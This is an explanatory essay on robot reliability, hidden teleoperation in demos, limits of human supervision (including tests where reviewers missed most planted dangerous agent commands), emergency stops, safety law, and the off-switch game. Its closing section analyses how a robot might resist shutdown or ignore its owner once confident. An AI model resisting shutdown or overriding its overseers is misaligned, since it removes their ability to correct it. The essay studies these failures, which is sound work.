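Reliability varies a lot even with one model, according to DeepMind's figures for Gemini Robotics 2, listed in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Apollo 2 is the humanoid that put away the watering can, and the Franka Duo is a pair of arms with simple grippers.

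| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2 | Picking up objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2 | Picking up objects from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2 | Picking up objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2 | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2 | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2 | Using a dustpan | 32% |
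| Franka Duo | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo | Sorting tools into kits | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

Apollo could take a bulb out far more reliably than it could put one in, probably because it has to line up the threads before screwing it in. The lower success rate matters more to a household that wants a bulb changed. The grippers did better than the five-fingered hands on most tasks, but they were also given different tasks, so we can't tell how much the fingers mattered.

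In November, DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 real-world tasks, such as serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. The gains are presumably relative, so if the baseline was Gemini Robotics 2, a task that model completed 40% of the time would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time.

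The most impressive result came from a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, with a success rate of 96%. DeepMind hasn't disclosed how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or whether it kept pace with the line. The true success rate could be as low as 80% if the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, but is almost certainly between 95% and 97% if it succeeded in 2,400 of 2,500.

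It also matters whether an attempt means one bracket or a full container. A robot that puts away each toy with 96% reliability will clear a room of 14 toys only about 56% of the time. Apollo at Mercedes and Figure's robot in the rented homes could therefore be about equally good at handling a single object, even though their headline numbers are 40 points apart. (Figure's 56% is an average over three chores, so this comparison is only rough.)

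### Is somebody steering?

A success rate is no evidence of autonomy if a hidden operator did the work. When the *Wall Street Journal* tested 1X's home robot NEO in October 2025, a voice said, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes the exchange and records the company's reply to the publicity. Bernt Børnich of 1X wrote that everything the company's video presented as AI was fully autonomous and that he hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous robot" in 2026.

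By late 2026 the company claimed on its website that "NEO works autonomously by default", and offered to schedule a human "1X Expert" for any chore the robot doesn't know. This seems to conflict with Компьютерра's October report of an operator, unless NEO knows very few chores. It is also unclear how many customers have one at home. Компьютерра described it as on sale, but *1X NEO Review (2026)*, a blog post from the same month (Mchunu, 2026), described it as available for pre-order.

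Remote operation is honest if the customer knows about it. The operator puts the dishes away, and the recordings help train the robot. But a buyer who expects an autonomous robot should know how many of last week's chores a person did, and 1X could count them from its own logs.

Doubts about Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, arose because Tesla had not been open about its operators. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes how an Optimus handing out water at "Autonomy Visualized", a December 2025 event in Miami, knocked some bottles off a desk, raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. People who watched the video online thought the gesture looked like an operator pulling off a headset. At an event the year before, people had secretly controlled some of the Optimus robots that served drinks and played games with guests, and at least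 one robot told guests so.

The gesture suggests that someone was steering the robot in Miami, but doesn't prove it. Tesla has trained its robots on the movements of workers in headsets and motion-capture suits. If some recordings included a worker taking off the headset, the robot could have learned the gesture and made it on its own. That seems less likely than a live operator, because engineers would normally cut such moments from the training data. Tesla did not immediately answer *Fortune*'s questions. Elon Musk has said that AI controlled the robot in other demonstrations, including one of kung fu.

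Robot makers often don't say whether a person was controlling the robot in their videos. On October 28, 2026, Token Runner set out to check ten videos from six companies for such a statement, either on the video or on the maker's page. Figure described the robot as autonomous for all three of its videos, and AGIBOT partly labelled its one. Five videos from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH gave no indication, and Token Runner could not check the one from 1X. Ten videos are a small sample, and a label shows only what the company claims. But companies know who was controlling the robot when they filmed, so they could easily add a label.

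### What should a demonstration disclose?

The maker should state who chose the robot's movements and steps in each scene, and how often a person intervened. This includes help that viewers might not think of as steering, such as an engineer typing the next step when the robot gets stuck. The maker should also show the footage uncut and at normal speed. Rivière and Denain found that videos of robots tidying bedrooms often ran at up to ten times normal speed.

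Viewers also need to know whether the robot had practised in that room or with those objects, what counted as success, and how many attempts failed. A few successes can't demonstrate high reliability. To be 95% confident that a robot fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Figure disclosed much of this information for Helix 2.5, including the number of attempts and four hours of video. DeepMind disclosed much less about the Mercedes pilot.

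A robot's maker shouldn't be its only judge, even if the maker is candid. In *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, itcanthink favours tournaments such as RoboArena, a community-run service that compares different developers' policies and gives each a chess-style rating. Volunteers carry out the comparisons, however, and itcanthink's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes volunteer teams that often didn't complete the evaluations assigned to them. A paid laboratory with no robot of its own to sell would have less reason to leave evaluations unfinished, but somebody would have to pay for its robots and for the staff who reset the scene after each attempt.

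### How small errors add up

A robot that gets 99% of its movements right sounds dependable. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, though, it makes about 100 errors. A task that needs many correct steps in a row is even less forgiving. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n$$

If a robot has a 99% chance of completing each step of a task, independently of the others, it finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). Raising the chance to 99.9% per step lets it finish about 90% of the time.

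These figures assume that one error ruins the task. A robot that notices its errors can often try again. If it notices a share $d$ of its failures and retries each of those once, the success rate for a step rises to

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,d\,p$$

With $p = 0.99$ and 100 steps, a robot finishes 60% of the time if it notices half its failures, 90% if it notices nine in ten, and 99% if it notices all of them. Noticing nine in ten failures helps as much as making the movements ten times more reliable, which may well be harder.

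Retrying helps with less reliable skills too. If Apollo seals a ziplock bag on 40% of its attempts, three independent attempts would seal it 78% of the time. But the attempts may not be independent, because a robot that misjudges where the edge of the bag is could make the same mistake three times. When Figure's robot missed the last toy in a living room, it sensibly changed its angle before trying again. A robot also can't retry after it has torn the bag or dropped a glass.

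Noticing failures is also difficult. Hansen and Xu report that DeepMind's planner, ER 2, identifies key moments in a video with 91.3% accuracy, but a robot could be worse at detecting a loose grip than at detecting a can landing in a bin. False alarms can also do harm, because a robot that wrongly detects a failure may undo good work. Anthropic tested language models as supervisors of a vision-language-action model (VLA) and found that the combined system did worse than the VLA alone. With the best supervisors, the drop was small, and they helped on tasks that the VLA couldn't do by itself.

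When a retry fails, the robot can still request help from a person, as Vulcan does. At 99.9% reliability and 10,000 items a day, it would need help about ten times a day, so one worker could look after many robot arms. A household robot with the same reliability might make only a few hundred movements a day and could go days without needing help. At 95% reliability, it would need help so many times a day that its owner might reasonably choose to do the chores herself.

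### Why software is further ahead

Digital agents have recently improved quickly on a demanding test of unaided work. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents can complete freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent succeeds if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

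Figure's robot scored higher, at 56%, but its tasks were much easier. It had trained on three chores that take a person a few minutes, whereas the index covers varied professional projects. But even a high score on the index wouldn't mean that an agent could replace a freelancer. Epoch AI judged in February that tasks in digital-work benchmarks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. A real client may change the brief halfway through or forget to mention what matters most.

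Robots lag partly because they have less to learn from. People have written a great deal of text and code, but until recently few recorded physical details such as how hard they grip a plate. Figure's *Introducing Index* calls transfer "a data problem" and describes an app that collects recordings of people doing physical tasks. According to 腾讯科技, the app now brings in about 35 minutes of recordings every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording nonstop. The rise from 9% to 56% in Figure's test supports this explanation, though many failures remain that may have other causes.

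Practice is also easier for software. A coding agent can run a program's tests, read the error message and try again 50 times in an afternoon, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. When a robot practises making a bed, somebody has to unmake it before the next attempt. Simulators help, but they reproduce travel across a room better than contact with a floppy duvet. This is partly why delivery robots are ahead of household ones. Robots also need more practice than people. According to DeepMind's Kanishka Rao, cited in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, people adjust after one or two mistakes, while robots learn far less efficiently.

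It is hard to predict how long the lag will last. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges for robots said he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both within months, using only cameras and more demonstrations. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what such simple hardware could do. But the robots were not yet dependable, with an average success rate of only about 52% across the challenges, according to Rivière and Denain.

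## Can people supervise such a machine and stop it in time?

Even a robot that fails only once in a thousand movements needs supervision, because that failure may happen next to a child. People are good at setting tasks, checking plans and answering a machine's questions. But they are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they react too slowly to stop a sudden movement, so automatic equipment has to stop it.

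### Approving and watching

Suppose a robot is about to empty a pan of oil into the sink. If its owner is in the loop, the robot holds the pan until she approves, which may take a while if she is busy. If she is on the loop, the robot pours the oil unless she stops it, so she has to be watching at the right moment.

Nobody can approve every choice such a machine makes. A robot that makes 50 movements a second would need 3,000 approvals a minute. People can approve a goal, such as cleaning the kitchen, or a step, such as emptying the pan, but they have to leave the movements to the machine. They can watch the movements, though this helps only if they notice a mistake and know what to do about it.

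### What automation leaves to the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why people are so bad at supervising automated systems. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the people who run chemical plants and similar processes. The designers of these systems often regarded operators as unreliable and automated whatever they could. Operators kept the tasks nobody had worked out how to automate, which tended to be the hardest, and lost the easy daily work that had kept them in practice.

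An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. After months of watching a computer do this, he may overcorrect like a beginner. He takes over only when something has gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual after his own has declined. Bainbridge also worried that although the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, their successors would never have had that practice.

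An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who must take over in ten seconds has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge cites studies showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

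Supervision is also harder when the computer makes better or faster decisions than the operator, who can't check each one as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The computer may hide a developing fault by compensating for it. A robot with a slipping finger joint, for example, might grip harder and harder and seem to work normally until it drops a dish. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously.

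Bainbridge's paper is about process plants and aircraft, and some of it applies less to robots. A person who looks after 20 mediocre robots gets calls all day and stays in practice, and Bainbridge herself notes that frequent alarms have this effect. Supervisors get less practice as the robots improve. If the robots need help only twice a year, the supervisor will have forgotten how to give it, which is why Bainbridge thinks the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. She suggests a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes they shouldn't build the plant.

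### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents provide much better data on supervision than robots do, because their makers can record each approval and interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and about a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models.

By default, Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) So as people gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in when needed (being "on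 the loop").

Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. They show that somebody was watching, but not that the person would have caught a dangerous mistake. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most turns were also easy to watch, with a median length of 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, past the half-hour limit that Bainbridge describes.

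Among the million actions by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were less involved in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in very simple ones (87%). Claude classified the actions itself, without access to everything customers did with the output. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a mistake, so a study of kitchen robots would presumably find many more irreversible actions.

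An experiment later in 2026 directly tested whether reviewers catch dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

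The people caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%, and let through the other 110.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it was about to replace manual approval with the classifier as the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete her own database. Even so, 13.6% is so low that reviewers could catch three times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them. The company's other figure, that users approve 97% of requests, is weaker evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless and even a very careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

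Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. They probably rejected some plans over taste rather than danger, but the rejections suggest that people read plans. A household robot might therefore do better to show its owner one plan for the evening, including what it will throw away, than to ask her 40 questions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers rely on.

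### How many robots can one person look after?

If robots call for help when they need it, one person can look after several. Suppose each robot works alone for 28.5 minutes and then needs 1.5 minutes of a supervisor's time. Each robot takes up 1.5 minutes in every 30, so the largest number that one person could serve is

$$N_{\max} = \frac{28.5 + 1.5}{1.5} = 20$$

This ceiling assumes that each robot calls exactly when the supervisor becomes free, but real robots would sometimes get stuck at the same time. If the time between calls and the length of each call vary randomly around these averages, a standard queueing calculation gives the following results.

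| Robots | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 21 seconds |
| 10 | 48% | 1 minute |
| 15 | 70% | 2 minutes 16 seconds |
| 20 | 87% | 4 minutes 38 seconds |

With 20 robots, the average wait for help is three times as long as the help itself, and the supervisor hardly gets a break. Ten is more sensible, at least if a robot can safely wait a minute. A robot stuck with a half-folded towel can, but one holding a tray of drinks at an angle may not be able to.

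Each call takes longer if the supervisor needs time to understand the scene. Thirty extra seconds would turn 1.5 minutes of help into two, and the ceiling would fall from 20 robots to 15. Robots that could work alone for an hour between calls would roughly double the ceiling. Most of the gain from better robots therefore comes from fewer calls, but fewer calls also leave supervisors out of practice.

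The calculation also leaves out mistakes that the robot doesn't detect. A robot that mistakes a passport for an old leaflet and throws it away doesn't call anyone. A supervisor with 20 robots has about 13% of her time left to look for such mistakes, or about 24 seconds per robot each hour. One person can therefore help many more robots than she can watch for undetected mistakes.

### Waymo's remote staff

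Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, has remote staff who help its cars when needed but don't watch any particular car throughout its journey. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to the next free person with the right training, who might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle.

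In a letter that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published, Waymo wrote that its driving system keeps making decisions while it waits for advice from a remote assistant, and can reject that advice. The car usually works out what to do before the assistant answers. In one example, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that route.

This arrangement avoids two of the problems with human supervision. The staff don't have to stare at uneventful video, and nobody's safety depends on their reaction time. Advice takes seconds to arrive, and a car travelling at 25 mph covers 56 metres in five seconds, so Waymo doesn't use remote staff to avoid collisions. The staff get plenty of practice because they take questions from the whole fleet, but they haven't followed the journey and have to understand each situation quickly.

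Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all of them refused to disclose it, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's published figures do set an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars made about 400,000 trips a week, so even staff who were never idle could have spent at most 106 seconds on the average trip. If the cars averaged 15 mph, this would cover about 4.4% of their driving time, slightly less than the 5% in the robot example. The true share must be lower, because staff need to be free when calls arrive, and some of them deal with collisions and the police.

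Other companies give remote staff more power. Tesla told Markey in its letter that its operators can, as a last resort, take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. An operator could move a stranded car out of traffic sooner than a recovery crew could, but the operator's view of the road and the network delay then directly affect safety. Waymo has a more limited tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training.

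Every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but when it needs a person to interpret a confusing scene, it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

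Markey's office also criticises Waymo for employing about half its remote staff in the Philippines. The network delay from there is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 within the United States, but the difference seems unimportant because a person takes seconds to answer. The complaint that these workers need only a Philippine driving licence is more serious, since they might not know an American rule about school buses. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules, and the report doesn't establish where the assistant in the school bus case worked.

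These questions will matter more as Waymo's fleet grows. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target date for reaching that size. At February's ratio of staff to cars, 20,000 cars would need about 470 people on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because its cars have been sending fewer requests for help per mile.

### How much room does a stop need?

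When a person walks towards a moving machine, the machine has to stop before she reaches it. The international standard ISO 13855 gives a formula for how far away it must detect her:

$$S = K\,T + C$$

Here $S$ is the protective distance and $K$ is the speed at which she approaches. Engineers commonly set $K$ to 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. $T$ is the total time from detecting her to the machine standing still. The margin $C$ allows for things like an arm reaching past the sensor.

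If a person walks towards a machine at 1.6 metres per second and it takes 0.5 seconds to stop, she covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the machine must begin stopping when she is at least 0.8 metres away, plus a safety margin. If it takes 2 seconds, the distance is 3.2 metres plus the margin, which is more than most kitchens allow. If the robot is also moving towards her, it needs extra room for its own movement. Homes are harder still because a child may run at 3 metres per second and cover 1.5 metres even during a half-second stop.

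Reasoning models are too slow for this. Google's example program prompts ER 2, DeepMind's planning model, about once a second. A person could step in front of the robot just after one prompt, nearly a second before the next. If the model then took another second to answer and the robot took half a second to stop, $T$ would be 2.5 seconds and the distance would be 4 metres plus the margin.

A safety-rated stop must also be extremely reliable. Engineers test and certify it separately from the learned model, and often build it with a laser scanner connected to a small dedicated computer. Robot makers commonly aim for a grade called performance level d, which allows no more than about one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, or 114 years of continuous use. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence through trials alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure.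 Engineers instead build the stop from simple parts with known failure rates, often in duplicate, and design it to halt the robot if a part fails. They can't calculate the failure rate of a general reasoning model from its parts in this way.

Google DeepMind's robot models can detect a person entering the work area and stop, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The feature could still prevent accidents, for example by noticing a child near an electrical socket, which a laser scanner can't recognise as dangerous. Google DeepMind also forbids users to rely on ER 2 for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Since a humanoid can injure someone almost anywhere, a developer who follows this rule needs separate safety equipment.

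### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

Cutting the power works well for a robot arm bolted to the floor, because brakes lock its joints and it stays where it is. A humanoid on two legs balances by constantly adjusting its motors. Without power it behaves roughly like a pole standing on its end, and its lean $\theta$ grows as

$$\theta(t) \approx \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the lean at the moment the power goes off, $g$ is gravity and $h$ is the height of the centre of mass. With a centre of mass at 0.9 metres and a lean of only two degrees, the robot reaches 45 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. If its knees go limp, it comes down sooner. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall could hit anybody within about that distance, so an emergency stop that simply cut the power could injure the person it was supposed to protect.

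Engineers distinguish a category 0 stop, which cuts power at once, from a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the machine has slowed down safely and then cuts power. Digit, Agility Robotics' two-legged warehouse robot, has a category 1 stop that keeps the power on until it can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Its safety computer provides functions at performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

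Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of the company's Digit robot whose safety controller was outside its body. When communication between the robot and the controller failed, the robot fell over, so the safety equipment had created a new danger. The company then put the controller inside the robot, but still kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers. A controlled stop depends on the motors, the battery and the balancing software, any of which could have failed.

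Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is supposed to work near people without barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how it steps aside, stands still or sinks to its knees when it detects someone. Kneeling looks submissive but makes mechanical sense, because a robot that is already low has much less far to fall. A dedicated onboard Nvidia computer runs the AI that detects people. Agility can test this AI thoroughly because it does one narrow, fast task, unlike a general model that also works out where to put the boxes.

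Agility's chief executive told ITPro in *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* that no humanoid robot was yet certified to work outside a protected area. Melonee Wise, a former Agility executive, explained part of the difficulty to Tech Briefs. Wheeled warehouse robots mostly stay safe by avoiding contact and stopping when someone gets too close, but a humanoid has to touch things to do its job and must keep balancing after it stops.

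The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, requires an emergency stop and a protective stop that sensors can trigger. It grew out of experience with fixed arms, and the revised first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. A separate standard for robots that balance, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (25785-1), was a committee draft in June 2026. It covers machines that "could become unstable in the absence of power", so switching one off can itself be dangerous. A second part will cover how companies install such robots.

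The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. If Figure's humanoid fell on someone in a rented home, neither ISO 10218 nor the new draft would cover it. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is more relevant to homes, and its revision was awaiting approval in June. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lagged behind the technology.

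Even a robot that stops without falling may stop in the wrong place. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should define in advance what state a robot must reach when it loses permission to continue. For a robot carrying a pan of hot soup, freezing in a doorway could be worse than taking two more steps and putting the pan down. Engineers have to decide this beforehand because a person pressing a stop button has no time to work it out.

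### What does the law require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out the clearest legal duty of human oversight, requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, and override it. The overseer must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a button or similar control. A humanoid robot that collapses when stopped presumably wouldn't meet this requirement. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

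As passed in 2024, the Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so robot makers may have until August 2028.

Article 14 may not cover every robot that makes its own choices. AI in a machine generally counts as high-risk only if EU law requires an outside body to assess it and either the AI is a safety component or the machine itself is an AI product. A learned system that detects people and triggers a stop could meet these conditions. A vision-language-action model that folds towels might not if separate equipment handles safety. Article 14 would then apply to the part that stops the robot but not to the part that makes most of its choices.

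The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals more directly with moving machines. Where safety requires it, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor and alerts her to dangerous situations. It must also let her stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position remotely. She is therefore on the loop, but the alerts mean she doesn't have to watch all day. Technical standards will supply the detail, and the German standards body DIN lists a planned European version of the draft for balancing robots.

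In early 2026 China published a national framework of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, with a section on safety and ethics. Such a framework lists the standards that committees should write, covering everything from components to complete robots. Its effect on supervision will depend on what those standards require and whether regulators make them compulsory.

The United States has no general federal law that requires a person to supervise an autonomous robot. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces employers' broad duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. Agility Robotics mentions bipartisan efforts in Congress to pass rules closer to the European ones. For driverless cars, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance, so each company decides how many staff it needs and how much network delay is acceptable.

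### Could a person meet these duties?

A supervisor in charge of ten warehouse humanoids under rules like those in Article 14 would need to know, for example, that the robots handle sealed boxes well and open bags badly, and that they sometimes report success after dropping something. Their maker can tell her this if it has tested them properly. She can't understand how a network with billions of weights chooses a grip, but she doesn't need to understand that to supervise the robots.

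She can also override a plan if the robots present it and wait. It is much harder for her to avoid trusting them too much. Under Article 14, she is supposed to remain aware of this tendency, but awareness may not be enough to overcome it. The testers who missed 86% of dangerous commands knew they were being evaluated, though not for what. After the robots have made correct decisions for two hours, a supervisor may well approve the next one without reading it.

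A stop button is of limited use against sudden dangers. Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second turns towards a worker. If the supervisor takes a second to understand what is happening and half a second to press the button, and the robot takes half a second to stop, it will travel nearly 2 metres. This assumes she is already watching that robot. If she supervises ten robots and divides her attention equally, each gets 10% of it. The button is more useful for slower problems, such as a robot that keeps stacking boxes against a fire exit.

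A person could therefore meet the duties if regulators judge the whole arrangement, including the automatic stops, the alarms and the number of robots she looks after. A company that relies on her attention to prevent collisions has given her a job nobody can do, however well it trains her. This also affects who is to blame after an accident, since her name may be on the form that assigns oversight.

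An inspector could test the oversight by staging mistakes, as Anthropic did, and measuring how many the supervisor catches and how quickly. Bainbridge warns that artificial failures would make operators distrust the system, so it would be better to use a simulator or tell the supervisor afterwards which mistakes were staged. The inspector should run the test late in a shift, because Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests than at the start.

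## Will a machine with its own judgement accept correction?

A supervisor can correct a robot only if the robot lets her. Deference is an agent's readiness to let a person overrule it, correct it or switch it off. An agent that wants to serve someone but isn't sure what she wants has a good reason to defer to her. That reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident about what she wants, or as she makes more mistakes. Developers therefore write rules requiring their models to stop when asked. It is harder to establish whether the rules work, because models that judge safety questions well in writing can behave much worse when they steer a robot.

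### Why would a robot want an off switch?

A robot can resist being shut down even if it has no fear of death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It fails if somebody turns it off on the way, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, proposed a solution in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Developers would build the robot to pursue whatever its owner wants, while leaving it unsure what that is. Suppose the robot is considering throwing out a pile of papers on its owner's desk. Doing so has some value $U$ to her, which the robot can only estimate. It can throw the papers out at once, without asking her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait until she either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

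If the owner never errs, she allows the act when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of $U$ with every negative value replaced by 0. Without her, the robot can do no better than the larger of the act's average value and 0, and the first quantity is never smaller than the second:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

This is true because the owner chooses knowing $U$, while the robot would have to choose before knowing it. Knowing $U$ can't lead to a worse choice if the owner uses that information properly.

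Suppose there is an 80% chance that the papers are junk and clearing them is worth +10, and a 20% chance that they include something she needs and clearing them is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she saves the papers she needs. The robot does twice as well with a working off switch as without one. It also has no reason to switch itself off, which would be worth 0.

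The result depends on the owner's decision reflecting the value of the act. If a thunderstorm cut the robot's power half the time, regardless of what was on the desk, waiting through the storm would be worth only half of 4. The same robot would therefore protect itself from lightning but let its owner switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Nate Soares and others, who tried to alter a robot's goals so that it would permit a shutdown. At best, they produced a robot whose goals gave it no reason to choose between disabling the switch and pressing it itself.

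### What if the owner makes mistakes?

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the papers are junk or not. She blocks a good act with probability $e$ and permits a bad one with the same probability, so waiting is worth

$$8(1-e) - 4e = 8 - 12e$$

Acting at once is still worth 4, so the robot should wait only if $e$ is below 1/3. More generally, if the act is good with probability $p$, gains $G$ when good and loses $L$ when bad, a robot that would otherwise act should wait only if

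$$e < \frac{(1-p)L}{pG + (1-p)L}$$

With the same gain and loss as before, the limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more sure that the papers are junk.

| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
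| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is 99% confident does better to ignore its owner if she is wrong more than about one time in fifty. A robot that learns her habits over several years will often become this confident, so a reason to defer that depends on its ignorance would weaken as it learns. Theorists call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Ignoring a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and remark that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The danger is that a robot may be more confident than it should be. Suppose it believes it is 99% likely to be right about the papers, but robots with that belief are right only 80% of the time. If its owner errs 10% of the time, waiting would be worth 6.8 on average, but the robot acts at once and gets an average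 of 4.

High stakes can restore the robot's reason to wait. If the pile might contain a signed will, so that the loss from a mistake is 200 instead of 20, even a robot that is 99% sure should wait for an owner who errs up to 17% of the time. But the robot has to recognize that the stakes are high, which it can't do if it can't tell a will from a leaflet.

Developers can't fix overconfidence by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds robots for customers with varied tastes. The robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Any further uncertainty made them more deferential and less useful, and the loss grew with the number of available actions, which is large for a kitchen robot.

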